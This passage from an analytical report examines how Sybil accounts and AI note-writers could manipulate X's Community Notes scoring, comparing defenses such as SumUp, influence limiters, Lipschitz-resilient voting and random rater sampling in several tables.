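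Random sampling changes the result much more than a higher price would. If only ratings from a random 1 percent of contributors count for each note, the expected number of friendly ratings per note is 19 × 0.01 = 0.19. About 83 percent of the notes would get none, and only 1.5 percent would get two or more. The accounts' viewpoints don't affect these numbers, because the sample is drawn without regard to viewpoint.

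If X applied the same sampling to people who rate on their own initiative, a note with 60 ratings would keep 0.6 of them on average. X therefore has to ask the selected people to rate. Its filter can only withhold Helpful status, so it doesn't protect good notes from twenty hostile raters.

### Which limits grow with the number of accounts

Other scoring rules would treat the same twenty accounts differently. To compare them, some missing numbers have to be chosen.

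X has no trust links for SumUp to use, so suppose that honest contributors have vouched for two of the operator's accounts. The group then has two attack edges, neither of them close to the trusted collector. With 100 tickets and 1.4 million users, the rest of SumUp's bound is negligible, so SumUp lets through about two bogus votes on each note.

Suppose X sets the influence limiter to withstand 100 Sybil accounts with total damage of at most 1, measured as prediction error. Each account can then do at most 0.01 more harm than good, or 0.2 for the operator's twenty writers together.

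Lipschitz-resilient voting limits how far each account can move a score. For ten honest raters to raise a note's score from 0 to 0.40, each must be able to move it by 0.04. Twenty Sybil accounts can then move it by up to 0.80. *Robust Sparse Voting* proves that an ordinary median has no such limit, since one voter can move it arbitrarily far even when there are very many other voters.

The table's rows use different units, so it is best read one row at a time. The two bridging rows cover the case where all the accounts rate the note helpful and nobody else rates it.

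| Rule | 20 accounts | 200 accounts | 2,000 accounts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumUp, two attack edges in total | About 2 votes per note | About 2 | About 2 | Proved, as an average over randomly placed edges |
| SumUp, one attack edge per account | About 20 votes per note | About 200 | About 2,000 | The same |
| Influence limiter, set for 100 accounts | 0.2 over all notes | 2 | 20 | Proved, given honest feedback |
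| Influence limiter, reset for the actual number | 1 over all notes | 1 | 1 | Proved, given honest feedback |
| Lipschitz-resilient voting | 0.80 per note | The whole scale | The whole scale | Proved |
| Bridging, all accounts at +0.4 | Intercept of 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.37 | Calculated from the core formula |
| Bridging, accounts split between +0.4 and −0.4 | Intercept of 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.66 | Calculated from the core formula |

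Under SumUp, extra accounts are useless unless honest users vouch for them. The influence limiter can hold total damage at 1, but doing so disadvantages honest newcomers. Lipschitz-resilient voting doesn't offer that tradeoff. With these settings, 25 accounts can move a note across the whole scale from 0 to 1.

The limits also differ in whether they apply to each note or to all notes together. Under SumUp, the operator gets its two votes again on every new note, and under Lipschitz-resilient voting it can move every note by 0.80. The influence limiter's 0.2 is a total for all notes, and once the accounts have used it up, they must make accurate predictions to regain any influence. That would suit X well, because an operator with political or commercial aims will probably want to influence many notes.

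But the influence limiter needs honest feedback. Resnick and Sami allow the recipient of a recommendation to be a group of people who all see the same thing, as X's readers do. X would still need a verdict from these readers that the operator couldn't affect. Ratings from randomly selected contributors come closest, since very few would come from the operator's accounts. Nobody has tested the influence limiter with such ratings, and with only a few sampled per note, the feedback could often be wrong.

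### The platform as operator

X's six accounts write notes through the AI interface, so they cast no ratings and their influence over a score is zero under every limit in the table. Yet DiResta reports that they wrote 55 percent of all Helpful notes in September 2026. The limits cover only false ratings, so they don't restrict an operator whose notes earn genuine ones.

These three defenses assume that someone other than the writers' operator runs the system. SumUp relies on a trusted collector, the influence limiter on whoever records the feedback, and random sampling on whoever makes the draw. X can do these jobs when an outsider operates the writers, but the assumption fails when X operates them, because X would then be checking its own writers.

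Small differences in which raters X invites could decide whether a note passes. Suppose X asks 100 average raters about a note, half at +0.4 and half at −0.4, and both sides approve of it equally. At least 78 of them must rate it helpful for the intercept to reach 0.40. If 75 percent of all contributors would approve, a representative hundred would give the note an intercept of 0.38, and it would fail. If X happened to invite a hundred people of whom 80 percent approve, the intercept would be 0.42. An outsider who reran the published code on the published ratings would get the same result as X and see nothing wrong.

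There is no evidence that X has biased its invitations. X could help rule this out by committing to a random draw before anyone rates a note and publishing enough information for others to verify the draw.

X also pays less than outsiders do to write notes, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of AI writers doesn't control for running costs or for the size of the feeds. They plan a forum where different AI writing techniques can compete directly. Its results would be more convincing if someone outside X ran it.

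### What would restore a guarantee

Each remedy in the table deals with a particular power. None of them covers all four cases.

| Situation | Remedy | Effect on the operator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers only | One quota per operator, and one note per post | 50 notes a day instead of 1,000 at a hit rate of 10 percent, and one attempt at each post instead of twenty | The numbers follow from the rules; that X could identify owners is only argued |
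| Raters on one side | Nobody who controls a writer may rate that writer's notes from any account | Friendly ratings on each note fall from 19 to 0, but the accounts can still rate down other people's notes | Argued |
| Raters on one side or both | Only a random 1 percent of contributors count for each note | Friendly or hostile ratings fall to about a hundredth, so 19 become 0.19 on average | Proved for a truly random draw; nobody has published a measurement of the effect on X |
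| Raters on both sides | One rater account per person | The operator keeps one account, plus any that other people lend it | Argued |
| The platform as operator | The owner's name on every AI note, and a draw that outsiders can check | No numerical limit, but raters and researchers can see who wrote a note and whether the draw was fair | Argued |

X's ban on rating by AI writers would protect against cross-rating only if it applied to the people behind the accounts. The closest rule to a limit per operator is Twitter's rule that contributors may not share a phone number, but one person can have several numbers.

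Even a perfect limit per person wouldn't stop an operator from paying other people for their votes. Resnick and Sami mention a side market around Digg, where customers could pay to have users rate their articles highly. Twenty paid voters would each pass an identity check, and if they came from both political sides, they wouldn't need to fake their rating histories.

Random sampling is the only remedy in the table that works without knowing who owns an account. It would limit paid volunteers as much as Sybil accounts, because whoever paid them couldn't know in advance which ones X would ask to rate. But it does nothing about an operator who only writes notes, and it protects against manipulation by the platform only if someone outside the platform can check how raters were selected. Disclosure can't stop an outsider who lies about owning twenty accounts, but it works well for a company that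 has already published a list of its accounts.
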